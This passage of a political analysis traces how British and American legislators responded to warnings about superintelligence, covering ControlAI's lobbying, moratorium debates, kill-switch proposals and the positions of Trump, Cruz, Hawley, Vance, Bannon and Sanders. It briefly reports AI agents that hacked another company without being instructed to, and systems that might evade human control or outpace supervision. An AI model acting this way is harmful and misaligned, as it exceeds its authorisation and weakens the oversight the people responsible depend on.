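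All of these figures come from ControlAI or people close to it, and they cover only legislators who agreed to meet. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in Andrea (2026) that the group approached every lawmaker in the country. The two Houses and the three devolved legislatures have about 1,700 members, so only around one in ten can have accepted. The rest may have been busy or thought the subject ridiculous. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she trusts signatures more than compliments. ControlAI could learn more by inviting legislators in random order and comparing those it had met with those still waiting, much as Zelizer did with his briefings.

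lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, needed about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians, and ControlAI had only about three people briefing politicians in Britain. The comparison is less flattering if the measure is legislation. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign for a climate law in May 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their representatives, and the government announced a bill 18 months later. ControlAI reached the same age in mid-2026 with no government bill in sight. In its defense, most politicians already accepted climate change in 2005, while few had heard of superintelligence in 2024.

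### Canada, Germany and the United States

Andrea reports that by March 2026 ControlAI had briefed a total of 279 lawmakers across the countries where it works. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI says this work led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, at which Miotti testified. In the United States, with the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 congressional offices. It also has one person in Germany.

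ControlAI's method of getting meetings also works outside Britain. It is less clear whether the meetings persuade legislators there, because neither Andrea nor lgonza gives a rate of support for any other country. The Canadian hearings are the best sign that they do, since a committee has to take time from other work to hold them.

### What supporters did next

Hansard, the official record of Parliament, is the best place to check whether a signature led to action. On January 8, 2026, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a short debate in the House of Lords on keeping advanced AI under control. He thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes Hansard.

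Much of what followed resembled ControlAI's briefings. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said that modern AI was grown rather than built piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's 3 percent. He, Fairfax and Baroness Ritchie cited the 2023 statement, and Ritchie said she understood from ControlAI's briefings that no technical solution was in sight. They were using the material months after the campaign began, and none of the experiments on AI warnings followed people for that long. But ControlAI had also helped some of the speakers prepare, so their speeches don't reliably show what they remembered.

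Some supporters had been interested in AI long before ControlAI's campaign. Fairfax had worried about AI since he read a book called *The Silicon Idol* as a young man, and he first raised the subject in the Lords in his twenties. Viscount Camrose took a university course on AI in 1999 and later served as minister for AI. ControlAI may have helped people like them more by providing material and allies than by changing their minds.

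Supporters also worry about different things. Baroness Kidron spent most of her speech on Britain's dependence on American technology companies. In a July interview for Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (2026), Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in Parliament, complained that Britain was "being left behind" in AI development. She wanted the government both to invest in British AI and to recognize superintelligence as a security threat. A broad statement can win more signatures because people sign it for different reasons, but those people may not agree on a bill.

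### The moratorium debate

On January 29, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who supports ControlAI, asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. He pointed out that countries had agreed to ban chemical weapons and cut nuclear arsenals in difficult times. He also mentioned the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos in the 1980s. The committee proposed this limit before the technology could reach it, as scientists could then keep an embryo alive for only two days.

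Several peers who took the danger seriously still opposed him, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and wanted the government to consider legally requiring companies to let the AI Security Institute test their models. Lord Patel also expected moratoriums to fail and preferred measured regulation in cooperation with other countries.

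Lord Markham, a Conservative, compared AI with nuclear weapons. He said North Korea got the bomb even though enriching uranium takes huge plants that other countries can see. He argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would restrict the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on.

Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, not a one-sided one, so Markham was partly answering a proposal that Hunt hadn't made. But an international agreement becomes one-sided if some countries secretly break it, so the dispute depends on whether others could catch them. Goldsmith had given a reason for optimism three weeks earlier. The most advanced systems need state-of-the-art chips, which depend on a scarce supply of specialized machines, and they run in massive data centers. Al-Qaeda would struggle to get the chips or the data centers, but a government that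 already has both is a much harder case, and nobody in the debate really dealt with it.

### Amendments, a bill and a refusal

Labour MP Alex Sobel has gone further than any other supporter. On March 18 he proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. By May about 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement, so at most about a quarter of them had backed the amendment.

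Lord Clement-Jones, another supporter, proposed a similar "kill switch" when the bill reached the Lords, which suggests that the amendment never made it into the bill. The government rejected the kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

On September 8, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the bill's unusual definition of the term. A system would count as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security by subverting or getting around the human authorities in charge. This avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but a company might not know that a system had this ability until after building it. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that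 could help someone build superintelligence. The bill's effect would depend heavily on what counted as a precursor.

More than 70 members of the two Houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). By May, 93 members had signed the milder statement. If the two groups largely overlap, most of those 93 may have followed ControlAI from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. Parliament had set the bill's second reading for November 13, but bills from ordinary members rarely become law without the government's help.

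Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which in September called for an AI bill and a single regulator. LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* mainly cites privacy and people's right to challenge decisions made with AI as the reasons, not extinction. The amendment, the bill and the committee's report therefore owe a lot to one persistent politician. He has reached the third step of commitment and has kept going against his own party's government, so his position is probably already durable. Most of the other supporters have not visibly gone beyond the second step.

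### Why there is still no government bill

Labour has not formally abandoned its promise of binding rules. In December 2025 the technology department said that AI was already regulated and that its position had not changed, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the January 8 debate, Lord Leong, speaking for the government, said that existing regulators should regulate most AI where people use it, and he doubted that a single bill could cover everything. Clement-Jones asked whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. Three weeks later he added that nobody could regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator.

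Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered Hunt, declined to speculate about legislation. She argued that Britain would be safest if it became a leader in developing and deploying AI. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) presents this argument as her way of dismissing the moratorium. It doesn't answer Hunt's worry, because being ahead would not protect a country that built a system nobody could control. Her argument does make sense for ordinary security threats, where better technology helps a country defend itself.

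ControlAI has also mostly talked to people who don't decide what the government does. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, and a count of meetings can't show what changed anyone's mind. But a campaign can have the support of a hundred backbenchers and peers and very little access to the people who draft government bills.

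Burnham's warning in November came from the government's own researchers. He then promised to seek an international agreement but did not introduce a bill. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, but by May, two months before Burnham took office.

### "If the AI executives are worried"

Baroness Cass, a pediatrician and ControlAI supporter, made the simplest argument in the January 8 debate. "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried", she said, adding that everyone else should be too. Sunak had reasoned similarly in 2023. Both were following an elite cue from people with a great deal of money at stake.

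Warnings from AI executives about their own technology are more believable if they go against the executives' interests, but it is unclear whether they do. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, and investors like powerful products. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* calls the warnings of OpenAI's Sam Altman "fear-based marketing", and some legislators told García Martínez that executives were exaggerating to attract investment.

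The strength of the executives' warning as evidence depends on how much more likely they are to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cass initially thought there was a 5 percent chance of serious danger, and that executives would warn about a real danger 80 percent of the time. If they would also warn 40 percent of the time when there was no danger, hearing the warning should raise her estimate to only about 9.5 percent. If they would give a false warning just 8 percent of the time, her estimate should rise to about 34 percent. Suspicion of marketing therefore weakens the warning, but the warning is worthless only if executives are equally likely to give it whether or not the danger is real.

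Cass could also look for people with less to gain. When legislators raised the point about hype, García Martínez replied that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity. Fairfax based his debate on a remark by Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, about AI systems that might evade human control. Leong insisted that McCallum had not been talking about science fiction. McCallum doesn't sell AI, though he isn't an AI researcher either.

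A list of signatories has a different weakness, because it leaves out everyone who refused to sign. Tarassenko described the range of expert opinion more carefully than ControlAI's pitch did. He told the Lords that Hinton thought superintelligence was close, that Yann LeCun thought it was a long way off, and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were somewhere in between. Baroness Bennett, the main skeptic in Cass's debate, also relied on experts, saying that many of them saw a great deal of hype.

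The executives are also more believable on some points than on others. No one can measure the chance of human extinction, but executives know whether their engineers can explain how a model works. Amodei admits that they mostly can't, and that admission should probably worry a legislator more than his forecasts do.

The AI companies' behavior is harder to interpret, since they keep building the technology they say they fear. Hunt said each company feels forced to hurry because its competitors are hurrying. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. He may well mean it, but he is unlikely to have to act on it, because they probably won't all join.

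ControlAI trusts the executives about the danger but not about the remedy. When several of them called for slower development in September, Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat. These positions are consistent. Tenants should believe a landlord who admits that the wiring is dangerous, but they needn't accept his opinion on how long the repairs can wait.

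Cass drew the fairly modest conclusion that a law was needed so that companies would not make these decisions alone. The executives' worry is enough to justify such a law, because outside tests are worth having even if the danger is quite unlikely. A permanent ban would do far more harm than testing if the danger turned out to be imaginary, so a legislator who votes for one should have better evidence than the fears of the people selling the product.

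## Republicans who heard the warning and took different positions

Cass thought the executives' worry justified a law. Republicans in Washington have heard from the same executives and disagree about what to do. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has repeated on television an estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, and he favors light regulation. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri says he doesn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but he has proposed some of the strictest AI rules in Congress.

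### Trump's unease and his record

Donald Trump sounded worried about AI in 2024. In February he told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that it was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" and described a fake video in which he seemed to endorse a product. In June he told the podcaster Logan Paul that AI was alarming and that some people say "it takes over the human race". *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a web page accompanying Soares's book, lists that remark among signs that officials recognize the danger.

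That reading is generous, because Trump was reporting what other people say and seemed more troubled by fake videos. He had also promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order on AI, so he never had a plan to regulate AI despite his unease. In his 2024 remarks, he reached only the first step of commitment.

He kept the promise on his first day back in office, and within days announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture to build data centers. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. The following March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

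But Trump has restricted at least one AI company. His administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

In September 2026, two days after the resignation at Anthropic, reporters asked Trump about human extinction. He said he had no concerns about it and was worried about losing to China, The Indian Express reported. Asked about dangerous robots, he said the government would always have something to stop them, according to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*. People who fear loss of control dispute that claim, and Trump gave no reason for his confidence.

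On September 14 he went further, calling an AI takeover a "HOAX" in a series of posts and comparing it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centers, which he said pleased only China. The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* quotes the end of that post, where he warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

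House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a milder version of Trump's claim the next day, saying Trump meant only that people would not all be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Someone could agree with that and still fear a disaster in fifteen years, or one that killed a million people.

On September 29, Trump also signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* says he first proposed the new name to calm fears about AI, and that in October he called anyone who used the old one "THE ENEMY". His term also covers ordinary chatbots, so it is broader than what campaigners mean by "superintelligence".

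### Cruz, Greene and the ban on state laws

In March 2025 Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump, was a guest on Cruz's podcast. Cruz asked him how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Musk put the chance at 10 to 20 percent and said it might happen in the next five to ten years.

Three months later Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was defending a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. House Republicans had put the ban in Trump's budget bill. Senators can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if its provisions are mainly about money, so Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband funds. He argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in the race with China, and that Washington had been right to regulate the early internet lightly.

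The burden of state AI laws is real, though its size is uncertain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast points out that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions.

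Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the budget bill in May, when it passed the House 215 to 214. In June she admitted that she hadn't known about its ban on state AI regulation and said she would have voted no if she had. She argued that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, so it was dangerous to restrict the states. She later wrote that she was "not voting for the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films.

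In the same sentence she accused the ban's supporters of "destroying federalism", so it is hard to tell which worry mattered more to her. She never had to carry out her threat, because the Senate removed the ban before the bill came back to the House. She resigned from Congress in January 2026 after falling out with Trump, mostly over other issues.

Very little of the opposition in the Senate was about extinction. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written against the ban because they wanted to keep protecting consumers. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing power over their own laws. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, warned that states would have to choose between regulating AI and receiving broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect laws on children's online safety and her state's law against imitating musicians' voices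 without permission.

On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The ban would last five years, and states could keep laws like the ones she cared about if those laws did not burden AI too heavily. Critics thought this condition would nullify the exemptions. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the live show *War Room*, campaigned against the ban. One of his guests, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis, urged viewers to call senators. Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban.

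At about four in the morning on July 1, after a night of amendments, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

The 99–1 vote is weak evidence that senators were afraid of AI, because a senator who cared only about country singers voted the same way as one who feared extinction. The margin also exaggerates how unpopular the ban was, since its supporters had little reason to vote for it once it was going to lose. If Blackburn had kept to the compromise, the vote would probably have been close. Still, the opposition lasted. Congress left preemption out of its annual defense bill that December, and Trump used an executive order to target state laws instead.

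### Cruz after the vote

Cruz introduced his main AI proposal, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025, half a year after Musk's estimate. It would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules for two years at a time, up to a total of ten.

A year later Cruz sounded much more alarmed. On September 9, 2026, he told the hosts of the daytime talk show *The View* about Musk's estimate and said his reaction had been "Holy crap!" TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reports that he found the departing Anthropic researcher's comments "highly disturbing", and Libertatea's *Avertismentul care îngrozește omenirea* reports that he called AI a "catastrophic risk".

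That same week, Cruz told Politico, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots". Nellis (2026), in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, took this as a case for letting the industry do whatever it wanted. El Destape reports a fuller argument, in which Cruz said that America was only about six months ahead and that if the government shut the industry down, China would catch up and then pull away, leaving Americans with no means of defending themselves. He added that there had to be a balance.

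Cruz can believe Musk's warning and still want America to stay ahead of China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if America builds superintelligence first, 20 percent if China does, and 5 percent if both slow down. If America slowed down and China did not, the risk would rise to 20 percent. Let *p* be the chance that China would slow down too. An American slowdown then reduces the risk when 5*p* + 20(1 − *p*) is less than 15, which happens when *p* is more than one third. Someone who also fears Chinese domination would want a higher chance than that. So the dispute depends heavily on what China would do, and Cruz assumed it would speed ahead.

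His argument works best against a complete shutdown. Independent safety tests might take up a few weeks of a six-month lead, and Cruz seems to accept some rules of that kind. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he was working with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to revise an AI safety bill from 2023. Their draft also overrode state laws, which would have given Cruz some of what he lost in July 2025. It is unclear whether he would support the safety rules without preemption. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, so his alarm on *The View* has not yet led to a recorded vote.

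### Hawley, Blumenthal and the bill for damages

Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal led the subcommittee that questioned Sam Altman in May 2023. In July they heard from Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, and in September they published a framework for a law. Under the framework, an independent body would license the companies that build the most capable models, people harmed by AI could sue, and the government would restrict exports of advanced AI to China.

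Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to make clear that AI companies do not share the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post. When Hawley tried to pass it without a recorded vote in December 2023, Cruz objected, and under Senate rules one objection was enough to block it. The two Republicans were on opposite sides of AI regulation more than a year before Musk gave Cruz his estimate.

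In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, partly to look for signs of loss of control. The bill would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without taking part in the program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The department would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

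The bill had not received a vote when OpenAI's models carried out their cyberattack in July 2026. The two senators then wrote to congressional leaders that such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm AI agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley also opened an investigation of OpenAI on September 10 (Boston 25 News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

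Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI on September 30, where he said he did not know whether AI was an existential threat and complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He also rejected proposals to exempt AI companies from antitrust law or let them help write the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" safety pledge that the companies had made at the White House the day before, saying they could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

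In October Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced another bill. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes how it would extend the federal law against hacking. Someone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage would be liable and could face prison. The same would apply to a developer that knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

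RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that this is like making a carmaker pay when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison fits the article's example of hackers in China who impersonated Trump administration officials, but not the July attack, in which the agents broke into another company without being told to. RedState also objects that heavy penalties could slow American companies while China catches up. That objection is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how strictly courts would interpret "reasonable" precautions.

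None of these bills has become law, but Hawley and Blumenthal have stuck to their position. They were still pressing for their 2025 bill a year later, and Hawley was doing so against the president of his own party. Hawley reached his position without accepting the warning about extinction. He thinks a law that makes companies pay for damage is worth having whether the damage is a crashed hospital computer or something much worse.

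### Vance and Bannon

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, one of the most detailed accounts of how AI could destroy humanity. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues had published the scenario the month before. It describes companies that use AI to speed up their own research while racing China, and in one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

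Douthat asked whether the government could pause development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. That answer is more open than calling the danger a hoax, but he hasn't followed it with a proposal. Three months before the interview, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. On September 14, 2026, he told reporters that Americans shouldn't be scared. The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’* quotes him as saying it felt "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, which he said might be "a Trojan horse". He had voiced a similar suspicion as a senator in July 2024, so he did not take it up to please Trump. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that later in September he praised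 the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Bannon treats the same executives' warnings as an admission, while Vance suspects a trick. When the executives called for a slowdown, Bannon said the "Oligarchs" were "finally being forced to admit they've lied from the beginning". He has covered AI on *War Room* for years and employs a writer, Joe Allen, who specializes in transhumanism, the idea of using technology to move beyond human limits.

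In October 2025 Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In September 2026 he and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Bannon talked there about the arrogance of the people building AI. Bannon holds no office. The campaign against the ban on state laws is the best evidence that his show can influence people who do, though Blackburn had other reasons to change her mind.

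### What explains the split

| Person | View of the danger | Policy | Furthest act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Uneasy in 2024; a "hoax" in 2026 | Few federal rules; preemption | Order against state AI laws |
| Vance | Has read *AI 2027*; suspects the companies' motives | Cooperation with companies | Speeches and interviews |
| Cruz | "Catastrophic risk" | Light federal rules; preemption | Bill to exempt companies from rules |
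| Hawley | Doesn't know whether AI is an existential threat | Testing, licensing, liability | Several bills |
| Greene | Feared "skynet" | States free to regulate | Threat to vote against the budget bill |
| Bannon | Fears that AI will go rogue | Ban on superintelligence | Signed statement |

Distrust of technology companies only partly explains these positions, because Republicans on both sides share it. Hawley and Bannon distrust the companies and want to restrain them. Vance distrusts them too, but for him that is a reason to refuse the regulation they request. Many Republicans in Congress seem to think the same way. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes members who trust AI as a technology but distrust the biggest AI companies and dismiss the warnings as a money grab. So distrust turns Republicans against rules that the companies helped write, but it doesn't determine whether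 they support tougher ones.

Rivalry with China is a weak explanation of their differences for the same reason. At Hawley's hearing, his fellow Republicans Joni Ernst and Rick Scott both answered his call for new rules by warning about China. Yet Hawley is as hostile to China as they are, and in January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China. Trump, by contrast, agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 his Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. A president who mainly feared losing the AI race to China would probably be more cautious about such sales, though supporters say they keep China dependent on American technology, and they may be right.

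States' rights mattered a great deal to the governors, who would have lost power under the ban on state AI laws, but the principle seems weaker in Congress. Before he became a senator, Cruz worked on states' rights at a Texas think tank, in a center named after the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. Yet he wrote the Senate version of the ban.

Some Republicans talk about AI in religious terms that have little to do with economics. Hawley told a conservative conference in September 2025 that transhumanism was incompatible with American traditions, which he traces to Christianity. Vance, a Catholic, told Douthat that the Church was better placed than the government to provide moral leadership on AI. But Cruz talks about his Christian faith as openly as Hawley does, so religion doesn't predict which policy a Republican will support.

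Donors and investments may have made Trump a keener supporter of AI, but they don't seem to have determined his position. He bought millions of dollars' worth of stock in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) adds that technology executives compete for his attention and that data centers are visible signs of growth. But Trump promised to cancel Biden's order in 2023, before most of his Silicon Valley backers supported him. And Musk, who spent more than $250 million to help elect him in 2024, is one of the people warning about extinction.

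Trump's influence on the party is easiest to see in Johnson, who had to explain the "hoax" post to reporters, but Johnson had already said the day before the post that Congress should not smother innovation. Hawley, Bannon and Greene all went against Trump. Cruz had argued for staying ahead of China since well before that week, so his talk of killer robots need not have been a retreat from what he said on *The View* toward the president's position.

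These politicians' earlier beliefs are probably the best predictor of the positions they took. Hawley investigated Google as Missouri's attorney general in 2017, and Cruz has opposed business regulation for most of his career. Both men seem to have found in the warnings new arguments for what they already believed, much as Zaller's theory predicts. Greene fits this pattern less well, since she had little or no record on AI. With only six people, though, it is easy to find a pattern after the fact.

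### The case for Trump's position

A better argument for Trump's position than the "hoax" claim in his posts is that the risk is uncertain, that the government can already deal with dangerous companies, and that a new law could do more harm than good.

The first part rests on experience. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so politicians should want strong evidence before they hold back a useful technology. This argument is a little weaker because nobody would be alive to learn from a correct prediction. The warnings may also be self-interested, as critics such as Neil Chilson suspect.

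Trump's point about existing powers is stronger than his critics usually admit. He wrote that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June suggests that it can act quickly without a new law. A law passed in a panic might also lock in requirements that no longer make sense two years later. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* favors voluntary standards from NIST because NIST can keep revising them and companies are usually eager to adopt them. If China did not slow down in return, an American slowdown could sacrifice economic growth and military strength without making anyone safer.

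Trump's and Vance's arguments contradict each other. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, executives who ask for them are probably sincere. Vance suspects that the rules would help the companies. Different rules could have either effect, but Trump and Vance were talking about the same appeals on the same day.

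China may also be more willing to cooperate than Trump made it sound. He and President Xi Jinping have since discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are necessary, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

Existing powers are most useful once officials know that something is wrong. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, told Hawley's hearing that AI agents now do so much so fast that people often can't supervise them in detail. Companies use other AI systems to watch the agents. Painter wanted companies to tell the public more about their models' abilities and about incidents. Without a duty to report, officials may learn about a dangerous model only after it has done damage, or when its maker chooses to tell them.

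Trump's preferred guardrail also depends on who is president, and his successor could drop his policies as quickly as he dropped Biden's.

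## Bernie Sanders from job losses to a ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats and has run for president twice, also had firm beliefs before he heard the warnings about AI. He has argued for decades that billionaires and large corporations have too much power, and in 2025 he mainly feared that AI would give them more. By December 2026 he said his greatest concern was the future of the human race, and he wanted to ban superintelligence. He has no technical training, and he told the Senate that he failed physics in college.

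### Jobs first

Sanders had heard about loss of control by the summer of 2025. In the Gizmodo interview *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, he said he had just spoken by phone with a leading AI expert who feared that people would not be able to control the technology. Sanders called this "kind of the doomsday scenario". He didn't name the expert and added that someone he had spoken to the day before was much less worried.

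Sanders mentioned the doomsday scenario only after jobs and loneliness, and he described it as a fear other people had. He said "the most important issue" was that the benefits of AI would go to the people on top at the expense of workers. He called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, which would do nothing about an AI system that had escaped human control.

That October he published the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by his staff on the health, education and labor committee, where he leads the Democrats. It warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The figure came from an analysis that used ChatGPT, according to Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025). Sanders has since called the report "well-researched" in two floor speeches, but a chatbot's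 estimate of which jobs a machine could do is a poor forecast of how many people employers will lay off.

### The conversation with Hinton

On November 18, 2025, Sanders interviewed Geoffrey Hinton before an audience at Georgetown University. His office had promised a discussion of AI's effects on the country, the world economy and the working class (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders and ‘Godfather of AI’ to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). The Hoya's *Bernie Sanders, Nobel Laureate Warn Against AI Misuse, Potential Threats to Democracy* reports that Sanders argued at the event that AI worsens existing inequality.

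The conversation seems to have affected Sanders all the same. He referred to it on CNN on December 28, when he said that the "science-fiction fear" of AI running the world was not an outrageous idea, according to Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*. He also suggested a moratorium on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. But he still talked a great deal about work. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* quotes him asking whether Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel were "staying up nights worrying about working people". Sanders had spoken to at least one frightened expert before Georgetown, so Hinton probably didn't introduce him to the idea. But Hinton was a Nobel laureate he could quote, and Sanders has done so in nearly every major speech on AI since.

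In February 2026 Sanders went to California to meet people in the industry, with a particular focus on workers, as VTDigger's *Bernie heads to California to talk AI with tech leaders* (2026) reported. He came back with a broader complaint, telling the Senate on February 25 that he himself was "deeply concerned about the existential threat posed by AI", according to the Congressional Record (2026). Researchers in California had told him that the companies were building the plane while flying it, and Hinton had told him there was a real chance that people could lose control.

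Sanders said that training the most advanced models would soon take an octillion calculations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros), then mistakenly described this number as an amount of data. But the mistake doesn't affect his main point that the people building AI don't fully understand how it makes decisions, which many of them say themselves.

### A moratorium with two purposes

Sanders spoke again on March 24, going through jobs, children, privacy, democracy and the environment before asking whether AI threatened humanity's survival, according to the Congressional Record (2026). He quoted Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which he had questioned about privacy in his office the week before. He also cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes people out.

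Then he read from an open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 people, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, had asked AI companies to pause for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter was useful to him because it proposed a policy, which Hinton's estimate did not, and because it said that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", which is close to what Sanders says about billionaires generally. He could now treat human extinction as one more risk that a few rich men were imposing on everyone else.

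The next day he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed it with him. They called it a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). A draft of the bill also quotes a call from Hinton, Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence, although the bill would not prohibit it (U.S. Senate, 2026).

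Sanders later listed three conditions for lifting the moratorium. The first, that the government approve AI products before their release, is the only one that has much to do with loss of control. The others were that workers share in the gains and that data centers not raise electricity prices or harm communities or the environment.

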